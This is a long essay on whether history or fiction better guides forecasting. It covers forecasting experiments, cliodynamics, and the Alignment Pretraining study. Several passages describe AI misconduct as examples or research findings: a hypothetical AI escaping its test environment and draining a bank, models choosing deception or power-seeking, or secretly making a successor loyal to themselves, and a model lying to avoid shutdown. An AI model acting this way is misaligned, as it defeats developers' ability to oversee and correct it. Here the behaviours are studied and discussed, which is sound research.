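In the first two, each participant read a short text saying that the Allies had caused the Second World War, either by treating Germany harshly at Versailles in 1919 or by appeasing Hitler at Munich in 1938. Then, in what looked like a separate study, everyone read an invented newspaper article about the nuclear deal with Iran that described the American negotiators as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Participants estimated the chances, adding up to 100%, that Iran would use nuclear power for civilian purposes, build weapons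 or drop the programme in the next five years. If the historical lessons affected these predictions, people who had read about Munich would fear the results of a soft approach, and people who had read about Versailles would fear the results of a hard one.

On average, participants neither followed the lesson nor went against it to any reliable degree. But among the 132 Belgian students in the first experiment, those who said they knew little about the news did follow it. In the second experiment, with 392 British adults, the less informed also leaned towards the lesson, while the better informed leaned against it.

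The third experiment used American missile strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Participants read either that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or that they had prevented something worse, and then forecast how Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State would go. Ghilani and colleagues report that people who had read about provocation were more pessimistic. Their table of unadjusted averages shows the opposite, which may be a labelling error but makes the result harder to rely on. In the fourth experiment, participants read that an independence referendum had played either a major or a minor part in causing the war in Kosovo, and then forecast the future of Catalonia. Which version they read made no detectable difference to their forecasts.

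Ghilani and colleagues then pooled the four experiments and measured the effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. The overall effect was *d* = –.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The minus sign means that forecasts shifted in the direction of the lesson. With an effect this size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one whose lesson pointed to trouble would be the more pessimistic about 52% of the time.

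For people whose knowledge of current events was one standard deviation below average, the effect was –.24, which means that about 57% of random pairings of one person from each group would differ in that direction. For people one standard deviation above average, the effect disappeared. Even the –.24 is somewhat uncertain, because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the calculation allows the lesson's effect to vary between experiments.

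These results concern persuasion. Ghilani and colleagues never compared the forecasts with what Iran, the Islamic State or Catalonia went on to do, so the results don't show whether historical lessons improve forecasts. But the researchers randomly assigned people to read about Versailles or Munich, so any difference between the two groups came from the text and not from what people already knew about Iran. In the third experiment, the lesson was just as persuasive to people who didn't think the two military campaigns were alike.

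Learning about the present case before hearing anyone's analogy for it is a sensible precaution. Knowledge may not fully protect people, though, because the participants were mostly students and members of the public, and political scientists have also documented well-informed officials arguing from analogies.

### Specialists over twenty-five years

To find out whether knowledge improves a forecast, someone has to collect predictions, wait, and compare them with events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range predictions in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on shorter-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

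Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged forty possible changes to national borders, such as a successful secession. Tetlock counted people as specialists if their careers centred on the subject. In 1988, four of the 13 were specialists on nuclear weapons. In 1997, 11 of the 34 were specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. He did not select them as historians, but like historians they were judging what long-lasting conditions would lead to.

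The researchers used the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
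| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always answering with the true base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always answering "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always answering with the true base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always answering "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

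On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better over every time horizon. They gave countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from the others. When specialists put a country's chance above half, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Beating the true base rate is impressive because nobody could have known that rate in 1988 or 1997.

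Specialists who had published on borders predicted border changes no better than educated outsiders did. They had given an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, while the other forecasters had given 41%. Both groups did better than the base rate, so border changes were partly predictable.

Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts extended further ahead, about two and a half times as fast on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind bomb-making is better developed than the science of secession. A forecaster could predict much about nuclear weapons by asking whether a country had an active programme, whether it felt its survival was threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. Most of these are structural conditions in Gilman's sense, and they change slowly. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan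 were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

Longer forecasts are difficult partly because of the arithmetic. Someone who estimates a steady 10% risk for each five-year period should put the risk over 25 years at 1 – 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures.

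Tetlock and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of these results. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Every nuclear success also concerns the same three countries, so counting them at several distances and in two rounds of questions makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is.

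Forecasters who expected calm also score better after a calm period, even if their judgement was no better. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used in war during that time, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used, they would have scored worse for the same forecast.

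### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin made the best-known forecast from historical patterns that anyone has later checked. He began as a biologist and founded *cliodynamics*, a field that builds mathematical models of history. In 2010, when *Nature* asked experts where their fields would be in ten years, he forecast "growing instability" over the next decade in the United States and western Europe.

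His reasoning combined a theory with a cycle. The theory came from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's study of early modern revolutions, and Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the version that Turchin applied to the United States. It produces an index of political stress by multiplying three quantities:

stress = hardship among ordinary people × competition within the elite × weakness of the state.

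Hardship rises when wages fall behind output per person, and when a larger share of people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when more people seek high positions than there are positions to fill, or when elite incomes fall behind. State weakness is the government's debt relative to the size of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The index multiplies the three together, so a rise in one increases the effect of the others. If each rises by 30%, the index more than doubles.

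The cycle was simpler, with peaks in American unrest around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin wrote in the same letter that "another could be due around 2020".

Ten years later Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against archive counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots involving more than about a hundred people. They compared the years before and after 2010 in the United States and Britain, the two countries for which researchers had built models. Both kinds of event became roughly ten times as frequent, although the data stopped in 2018. In the United States peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s. France, Italy and Spain saw a similar rise.

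The comparison's one real strength is that unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years before 2010, depending on the country, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have forecast calm. Turchin and Korotayev contrast their forecast with Steven Pinker's argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence was in decline. Turchin was right when a simple method was wrong, and earlier graders of long-range forecasts could seldom show that a forecast had done this.

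Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*, argued that Turchin's forecast was lucky in its timing, because Covid-19 and the protests over George Floyd's murder both came in 2020. Davies also thought the forecast unremarkable, since the 2008 financial crisis and political polarisation were already straining the United States when Turchin wrote.

Journalists then made the forecast sound more precise than it was. In June 2020 Chan (2020) told readers of *Time* that Turchin had predicted major upheaval beginning around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev say the forecast was for the whole decade, not any one year. The longer period partly answers the charge that Turchin was lucky, since unrest had risen well before 2020, but it also makes the forecast easier to satisfy. Turchin gave no figure for how much instability would count as fulfilling it.

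The check itself also has weaknesses. Turchin assessed his own forecast, and no independent critic had agreed on the measure beforehand. He and Korotayev compared their archive with a separate record of American political violence and found similar broad trends, but that comparison ended in 2010, when the forecast began. Unrest also rose in much the same way in five countries, so a shock common to all of them, such as the financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, could explain the rise without reference to wages and elites.

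How much should one success change a reader's mind? Suppose someone gave Turchin's theory a 20% chance of being right in 2010. Suppose also that unrest had an 80% chance of rising if the theory was right and a 40% chance of rising anyway. When unrest does rise, the theory's probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

This is a real gain, though the theory is still more likely wrong than right. The economist Robin Hanson reacted similarly on Overcoming Bias, well before 2020. He noted that Turchin had found the fifty-year cycle in Roman and French history but not in Chinese history, and said the evidence only mildly raised his expectation of unrest.

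More tests would help, but cliodynamics has produced few. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews 127 works in the field. Of the 35 that mainly concerned Turchin's theory, 16 applied it to a case and only two set out to test it, one of which was Turchin and Korotayev's own paper.

The review also describes a failure that supports Devereaux's worries about turning the past into data. In 2019 several builders of the field's main database reported in *Nature* that complex societies had appeared before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. Critics showed that most of the relevant data were missing, and that the researchers had counted the gaps as evidence that people held no such belief. Using only what observers had recorded reversed the result, and *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021.

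### When the pattern has already ended

Turchin examined the causes of a calm period and concluded that the calm would not last. AI forecasting systems sometimes do the opposite and extend a pattern after it has broken. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, found cases of this while reviewing its agents' bad forecasts and describes them in *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* (2026). Most of the agents were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

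In one case, the question was whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had done so every two or three months that year, most recently in September. The agent put the chance of another amendment at 95% in both of its runs. No amendment came until March 2026. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.90, close to the worst possible.

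The agent's prediction was wrong for a reason it had already found. It had noted that September's package was a complete overhaul, timed to meet a legal deadline in mid-October, and that this might reduce the need for further action. Once the deadline passed, the cause of the earlier activity was gone. The agent dismissed the point because a long pause "contradicts established patterns". It failed at the fifth step of a historical analogy, which is to ask whether the cause still operates.

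Another agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because no mayoral election since 2001 had reached that total. But an independent candidate was courting voters who couldn't take part in the parties' closed primaries, and 2.2 million people voted.

FutureSearch says that its agents make this mistake more often than the reverse, but gives no counts. A forecaster who trusts patterns fails only when one breaks, so a search through failed forecasts will turn up broken patterns. Measuring the error would also require counting the times when the pattern held and the agent's confident forecast was right.

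### No record for historians of technology

Nobody appears to have collected and scored historians' forecasts about technology, as Arb did for three science-fiction writers. Paul David's comparison of computers with electric motors is one well-documented case, with mixed results. Turchin's forecast was about political unrest rather than technology. Tetlock's nuclear questions come closest to such a scored collection because they were partly about how a technology spreads, but the people who answered them were not chosen for being historians.

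Without such a record, no one can say how often historians are right about new technology, or whether they do better than novelists. Comparing Arb's percentages with Tetlock's scores would not help, because Arb counted how many of the writers' remarks came true, while Tetlock and colleagues scored probabilities on questions that researchers had written in advance, about events that mostly didn't happen. Ferguson may have good reasons for preferring science fiction as a guide to AI, but neither he nor anyone who prefers history can point to a better track record.

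It also remains unknown whether historical training improves predictions beyond what knowledge of the subject provides. A fair test would gather dated claims about technology from historians' books and articles, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with claims that engineers and journalists made at the same time about the same inventions.

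## How stories mislead, and how they shape what gets built

Forecasts drawn from fiction rest on invented events, while those drawn from history rest on real ones, even if they are sometimes the wrong cases. In conversation, people often treat the two alike. For example, when one person asks what would happen if a company built a very intelligent machine, another might reply that in *The Terminator* it led to nuclear war.

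### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, described this mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). *Fictional evidence* means events in a story that someone treats as real observations.

Yudkowsky points out that people talk about the *Terminator* films as though their events had happened on another planet much like Earth, and ask whether history will repeat itself. Hardly anyone believes that a film shows the real future, and he notes that viewers didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war.

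Yudkowsky was once arguing about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer when someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using what happened to a fictional character to defend a claim about the real world.

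Historians choose which cases to study, but novelists also choose how their cases turn out. If the machines rebelled in eighty of a hundred films about intelligent machines, that rate would reflect the films studios like to make and would not be evidence of how real machines behave.

A novelist also has to choose specific details, even when unsure of them. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real story would give the hero one weapon, and the reader wouldn't learn how sure the author was or what the author nearly chose instead.

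Yudkowsky allows one small exception, which is that Vinge's decision to write Blumenthal as he did is a real event and might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected. But Vinge may have needed a weaker character for the plot. Anyone who wants Vinge's opinion will learn more from his essay on superhuman intelligence, where he didn't have to make a plot work.

### Putting a possibility on the list

Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion with a film, even if everyone then rejects the film's scenario. If AI could turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, evidence that halves the list eight times leaves four possibilities, and two more halvings leave one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to reach a shortlist. Someone who opens by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has put one possibility on the shortlist without any of that evidence.

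The opposite mistake is to dismiss an idea because it has appeared in a novel. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), though his burned for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Roosevelt could have dismissed the letter because the idea had appeared in Wells's novel. Science-fiction authors, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "aren't prophets, but they also aren't anti-prophets". They advise readers to ignore fiction in the vast majority of cases and weigh the arguments directly.

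That advice is sound for judging how likely something is, but too strict for coming up with possibilities in the first place, because people can't weigh the evidence for something that hasn't occurred to them. Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932. The next year he worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, and he later said that he knew what this would mean because he had read Wells. The novel gave him a consequence to worry about before there was any experimental evidence, though it had no bearing on whether a chain reaction was feasible.

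A story can add to the list of possibilities, but readers have to judge its probability from other evidence, as with Leinster's home computer networks. Yudkowsky and Soares use fiction in roughly this way. The middle of their book is an invented story about an AI that escapes its makers' control, which they offer as one way things could go.

### Why detail convinces

Once a story is on the list, it tends to look more likely than it is. One form of this is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts. This is always a mistake, because whenever the whole story happens, the part happens too.

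In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations some time in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group's average was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A similar question about oil gave a smaller gap, and 245 Canadian students made the same mistake about floods.

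| Who answered | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and the suspension | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |

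Different people answered the two versions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. Mentioning Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group hadn't considered. That defence is partly right, but if the reminder was useful, it should have raised the estimate for a break by *any* route to at least 0.47%, which means the first group's figure was far too low.

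This defence doesn't work for another test, because the same people answered both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the researchers instead asked a new group *how many of 100 men* fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. In a group who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. Counting cases evidently helps people notice that one group is part of the other.

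Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* applies the forecasters' result to people who write elaborate histories of the future. A reader accepts a few strong claims at the centre and then accepts the rest along with them. Yet each uncertain detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose Ferguson's scenario of an AI model that empties a bank is extended into a plot with eight steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has about a 17% chance of happening.

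| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| 1. A company trains a model that is very good at hacking | 80% |
| 2. The model gets out of its test environment | 64% |
| 3. The company doesn't notice for a week | 51% |
| 4. The model breaks into a medium-sized bank | 41% |
| 5. It empties the accounts | 33% |
| 6. Customers of other banks panic | 26% |
| 7. The government closes all the banks | 21% |
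| 8. The stock market crashes | 17% |

No single step looks doubtful, but the whole plot has only about a one-in-six chance of happening. For the plot to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of almost 92%.

The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction if someone uses it to dismiss the story's ending. A stock market can crash for many reasons, including the ordinary end of an investment boom. If there is a 20% chance of a crash even when some step in the story fails, the total chance of a crash is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2, or about a third, which is twice the chance of the story. Refuting one step rules out the story but still leaves that 20% chance of a crash.

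### The pull of drama

Writers also choose plots that readers will enjoy. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct with no warning and nothing to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. So fiction can make a danger look both more spectacular and easier to survive than it would be.

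The critic Gary Westfahl (2009), in *Pitfalls of Prophecy*, sorted science fiction's failed predictions into seven fallacies.

| Fallacy | The mistaken assumption | One of Westfahl's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universal wealth | Everybody will be able to afford the new thing | Domed cities with moving pavements |
| Replacement | The new method will drive out the old one | A thought-recording machine that makes the pen obsolete |
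| Inevitable technology | If people can build it, they will use it | Atomic cars and rocket backpacks |
| Extrapolation | A trend will continue unchanged | Worldwide totalitarian rule by 1984 |
| Analogy | People will use the new thing as they used an older one | Private planes that stop at floating stop signs |
| Universal stupidity | Nobody will act to prevent an obvious disaster | A planet with standing room only |
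| Drama | One event or one hero will change everything | A woman who ends arranged marriage by demanding to marry for love |

Westfahl's counter-example to the last of these is how Americans came to accept unmarried couples living together. Most disapproved in the 1950s and most accepted it by the 1970s, but no single heroine changed their minds with a speech. A novelist would struggle to write that story because a plot needs characters whose actions drive events. The physicist and novelist John Cramer made a similar complaint in 1990, that stories have to follow a handful of characters while real technological revolutions involve thousands of important people.

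The same need distorts how fiction portrays politics. In the conversation with Liu and colleagues, Ada Palmer said that so much fiction is about empires because they are easy to write about, with power in a few characters' hands. A republic with 52 interlocking political offices is much harder. "Just try writing fiction about the European Union," she said. Leaders of technology companies who look for a model of the future in novels, or in the more colourful periods of history, therefore find many emperors and few committees. That prepares them poorly for thinking about AI, because standards bodies, regulators, courts and purchasing departments will decide much about it.

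Stories can also mislead readers about who will support AI and who will oppose it. ADH (2026), in *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, observes that science fiction's robot-haters, such as the bartender in *Star Wars* who won't serve droids, usually stand in for human bigots. A reader raised on such stories would expect progressives to defend AI systems and conservatives to distrust them. Instead, ADH sees many cultural conservatives in America in 2026 in favour of AI and many young progressives disgusted by it. This is one essayist's impression, and ADH concedes that the coalitions are not clear-cut. But it is plausible that these stories mislead, since a writer who uses a robot to stand for a persecuted minority isn't forecasting how people will feel about software.

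Westfahl's list is useful for finding weak points in a story, but he also used it to predict what won't happen, with mixed results. He said that huge solar power plants on the ground made little sense and blamed the fallacy of analogy, but solar farms now feed electricity grids all over the world. He called disasters that kill millions "extraordinarily rare in human history" eleven years before Covid-19 killed millions. He also admired a newspaper columnist who predicted the opposite of each of the year's tabloid prophecies and was always right. Betting against detailed stories is easy for the reason the eight-step plot shows, but it gives almost no information about what will happen instead.

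### Musk and the Culture

Stories can affect what gets built as well as what people expect, because some readers of science fiction have enough money to build what they read about. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Elon Musk what the world would be like in 2036.

In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk makes a series of predictions that build on one another. AI overtakes humanity, and humanoid robots let it do physical work. Robots then supply more goods and services than anyone could consume, so money stops mattering. Work becomes optional, like growing your own vegetables when the shop sells better ones. In the meantime, he says, the treasury can send people cheques without causing inflation, provided output grows faster than the money supply.

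Minton Beddoes kept asking how people who lose their jobs would live in the years before all this arrived. Musk conceded that the transition would be bumpy, then recommended Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels as the best vision of an AI future he had read. Minton Beddoes, who had begun reading them because of him, said she didn't find that future very appealing because the humans in it had so little power compared with the machines. Musk replied that they did have some, "in their small way."

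*Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Musk has cited Banks's books as the inspiration for his predictions, though he didn't say in the interview that his forecast came from them. His company SpaceX named two landing barges after Banks's spaceships, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have also said they like the work of Banks, who was a socialist.

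Two of the four assumptions Ferguson finds behind the novels are that AI leads to limitless abundance and that the machines' priorities agree with those of humans and similar species. For Banks both were speculative premises, but Musk needs reasons to believe them, and the novels can't provide any.

Banks also set his stories in a society that had long been rich, so they are of little use on the question Minton Beddoes was asking. The investor Vinod Khosla raised that question when he amended Elon Musk's prediction to say that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla thinks AI could replace most jobs and produce enough for everyone to live comfortably, but that a small elite might keep most of the gains if governments don't redistribute them.

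Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954) starts from a similar premise but ends differently. Machines make so much that citizens have to spend their days miserably consuming it all. Westfahl considers this silly, because any sensible society would think of a way out. But if Musk's audience had read Pohl instead of Banks, they could have come away dreading abundance, with just as much evidence for their view.

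None of this makes Musk wrong. He gave an argument along with the reading list, and rejecting it because it resembles a novel would be the mistake Yudkowsky and Soares warn against. His point about inflation is right within limits. But his claim that money exists only to buy things robots could make is weak, because people also use money to decide who gets things robots can't make more of, such as a house on a particular beach.

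### Reading the warning and building the machine

The historian Jill Lepore thinks the people building AI read a lot of science fiction but misread it. Business Standard (2026) quotes her accusing Silicon Valley's billionaires of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". In her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026), the "Artificial State" is a system, part fantasy and part under construction, in which machines owned by corporations govern people who never agreed to it.

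In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore cites E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) as a warning that has become more apt. Its heroine lives in a cell where a machine supplies everything she needs, and when the machine breaks down, everyone dies. Lepore complains that technology leaders prefer Heinlein and Asimov to Octavia Butler, Ursula K. Le Guin and Ted Chiang. She endorses Chiang's reading of the robot apocalypse, in which a machine told to make paper clips destroys everything to make more. Chiang argues that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without pity, and that the people who run corporations imagine machines would behave the same way.

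Lepore's charge doesn't fit Banks, who wasn't writing a cautionary tale about the Culture, or the case of rockets in the 1950s. It better fits *Her*, a 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI that eventually leaves him. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to the film when introducing a new model of ChatGPT. Even then, Altman may not have misread the film, since he could have understood the ending and wanted only the AI's voice.

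Chiang may be right that executives who fear the paper-clip scenario are projecting, but they could still be correct about how machines will behave. Whether an AI would pursue its goal ruthlessly depends on how developers train it and what it learns.

Lepore sometimes relies on stories herself. Asked whether the Artificial State was rising or falling, she pointed to voters who had removed officials for approving data centres, which is evidence. She then said that in the stories the machine always stops in the end because it runs into natural limits. But the machine stops because the writers wanted it to, which is not evidence that the Artificial State will fall.

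### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI can affect AI systems without first persuading any engineer. In a stage called *pretraining*, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels, film summaries and essays about machines that deceive their makers. When someone then addresses the model as "an AI assistant", it might behave the way that text led it to predict an AI would.

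Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is small by current standards. Each learned from about 550 billion *tokens*, or fragments of words. The researchers changed only the text about AI:

- The first model trained on ordinary web text.
- For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with sinister artificial minds such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
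- The third got ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the total.
- The fourth got the same amount of invented text in which AIs face similar temptations and behave well.

They then gave every model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seize power or otherwise work against its developers' intentions. One scenario came from *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about AI companies racing to automate their own research. In it, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, out of the documents to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

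| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations. The bad examples raised the rate of choosing the worse action by six points in the situations they covered and had no effect in others. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the better action, and the bad examples roughly erased it.

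Before release, developers put pretrained models through *post-training*, which teaches them to be useful and safe assistants. When Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model that had seen bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

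These are strong results for good examples, but they don't isolate the effect of fiction. The invented documents included research papers, news reports and lectures as well as science-fiction passages and film plots, and the filter removed sober discussion of AI along with stories. The models also chose between written options, and such choices are easier to influence than an AI agent's actions during a long task. The error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not repeated training runs, so a second set of models might give somewhat different figures.

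Developers have begun to act on the idea anyway. Finn reports that Anthropic has trained some models on made-up stories in which AI assistants give sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations.

### Foreseen or copied

If stories help to cause what they describe, a prediction may come true because somebody copied the story. Suppose a reader gives a novelist a 20% chance of having real foresight, and a gadget from the novel then appears. Rich admirers of the book had set out to build it, so it had an 80% chance of appearing whether or not the novelist had foresight. The reader's estimate should therefore stay at 20%. The gadget is evidence of the novelist's influence, but it is no reason to trust the novel's other predictions.

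The copying is still useful to a forecaster. Musk told Minton Beddoes that his life had been about making the future of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* happen, so his fondness for Banks is decent evidence about what he will try to build, though it is no evidence that he will succeed.

People usually copy the parts of a story that they like. An engineer may build a talking computer because of a novel, but nobody sets out to cause the loss of privacy that comes with it. So when a writer correctly predicts an unwanted second-order effect, as Leinster did with the neighbours looking each other up, foresight is a better explanation than imitation.

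AI weakens this rule, because a model can pick up behaviour from its training text that no developer wanted. A model that lies to avoid being switched off may do so because being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal, which is the danger Yudkowsky expects, or because its training text is full of machines that do the same. Training a model without such text is one way to separate the two explanations. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment still made the misaligned choice in 22% to 31% of scenarios. Some of those choices may have been guesses by a small model, but removing the stories did not remove all of the behaviour.

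## Using history and invention together

A forecaster can go back and forth between stories, which are good for noticing possibilities, and past cases, which are good for judging them. A sensible order for doing this has six steps. Suppose a city council is deciding whether to build a multi-storey car park that should last fifty years.

1. *Use history to find the slow-moving conditions and the base rate.* Most people live some distance from their work, and streets stay where they are for centuries. The council looks at forty similar cities and finds that demand for parking fell over a twenty-year period in four of them, a base rate of 10%.
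2. *Name the assumption that makes the past cases comparable.* In all forty cities, a car stayed where its driver left it until the driver came back.
3. *Invent a premise that breaks the assumption.* Cars can drive themselves, and most people can afford to ride in one.
4. *Work out the consequences.* A car can drop its passengers and go home or pick up someone else, so the car park empties. But empty cars add to the traffic, the kerb outside the station gets crowded, and the council loses its parking fees.
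5. *Go back to history for how institutions met similar pressure.* London has licensed cabs since the seventeenth century and has charged drivers to enter the centre since 2003. A council that charged for empty cars might persuade owners to park them after all.
6. *Name what people would observe early if each version were true.* If shared taxis are replacing private cars, ownership should fall first in the districts that have the taxis. If people are buying self-driving cars of their own, sales will hold up and more empty cars will appear on the roads.

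The council can then combine these estimates with the formula used earlier for Leinster's home networks. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that self-driving cars will be cheap and common within twenty years, and a 70% chance that demand for parking will fall if they are. If they aren't, the base rate of 10% still applies. The overall chance of a fall is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%. As before, the council gets only the 70% by working out what would follow from the premise. It has to get the 30% from engineers, or from the price and spread of the driverless taxis already on the road.

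The council can use the early signs to decide when to change its mind. Suppose that car ownership falls in the taxi districts, and that this is three times as likely if the premise is coming true as it is otherwise. The probability of the premise then rises from 30% to 56%, and the chance that demand for parking will fall rises to 44%.

Naming the assumption is the easiest step to skip, because something that held in every past case doesn't look like an assumption. For example, hardly anyone studying parking in 1990 would have thought to write down that a car needs a driver to leave its parking space.

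### What scenario writers already do

David Staley argues in *Why Historians Should Teach the Future*, written with colleagues, that historians have most of the habits these steps require. Like historians, scenario writers begin with a question, look for evidence and work with incomplete information. They infer more than their sources state, expect causes to be complicated, and end with an account they are ready to revise. Staley defines evidence of the future as "meaningful antecedents" in newspapers and trade journals, such as a report of a new device that few people have bought.

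This is a fair comparison except on evidence, since a trade journal from this year is evidence only about this year.

The article also describes a course that David Hochfelder teaches at the University at Albany. Students research the recent history of a topic, such as the legalisation of marijuana, and then write five scenarios about it. In the first three, current trends continue, speed up or slow down. The fourth describes the future the student would like, and the fifth includes a plausible event that nobody expects. If students wrote about parking this way, three of the five scenarios would describe different amounts of parking. Only the unexpected event would give them a reason to ask what all the trends had in common.

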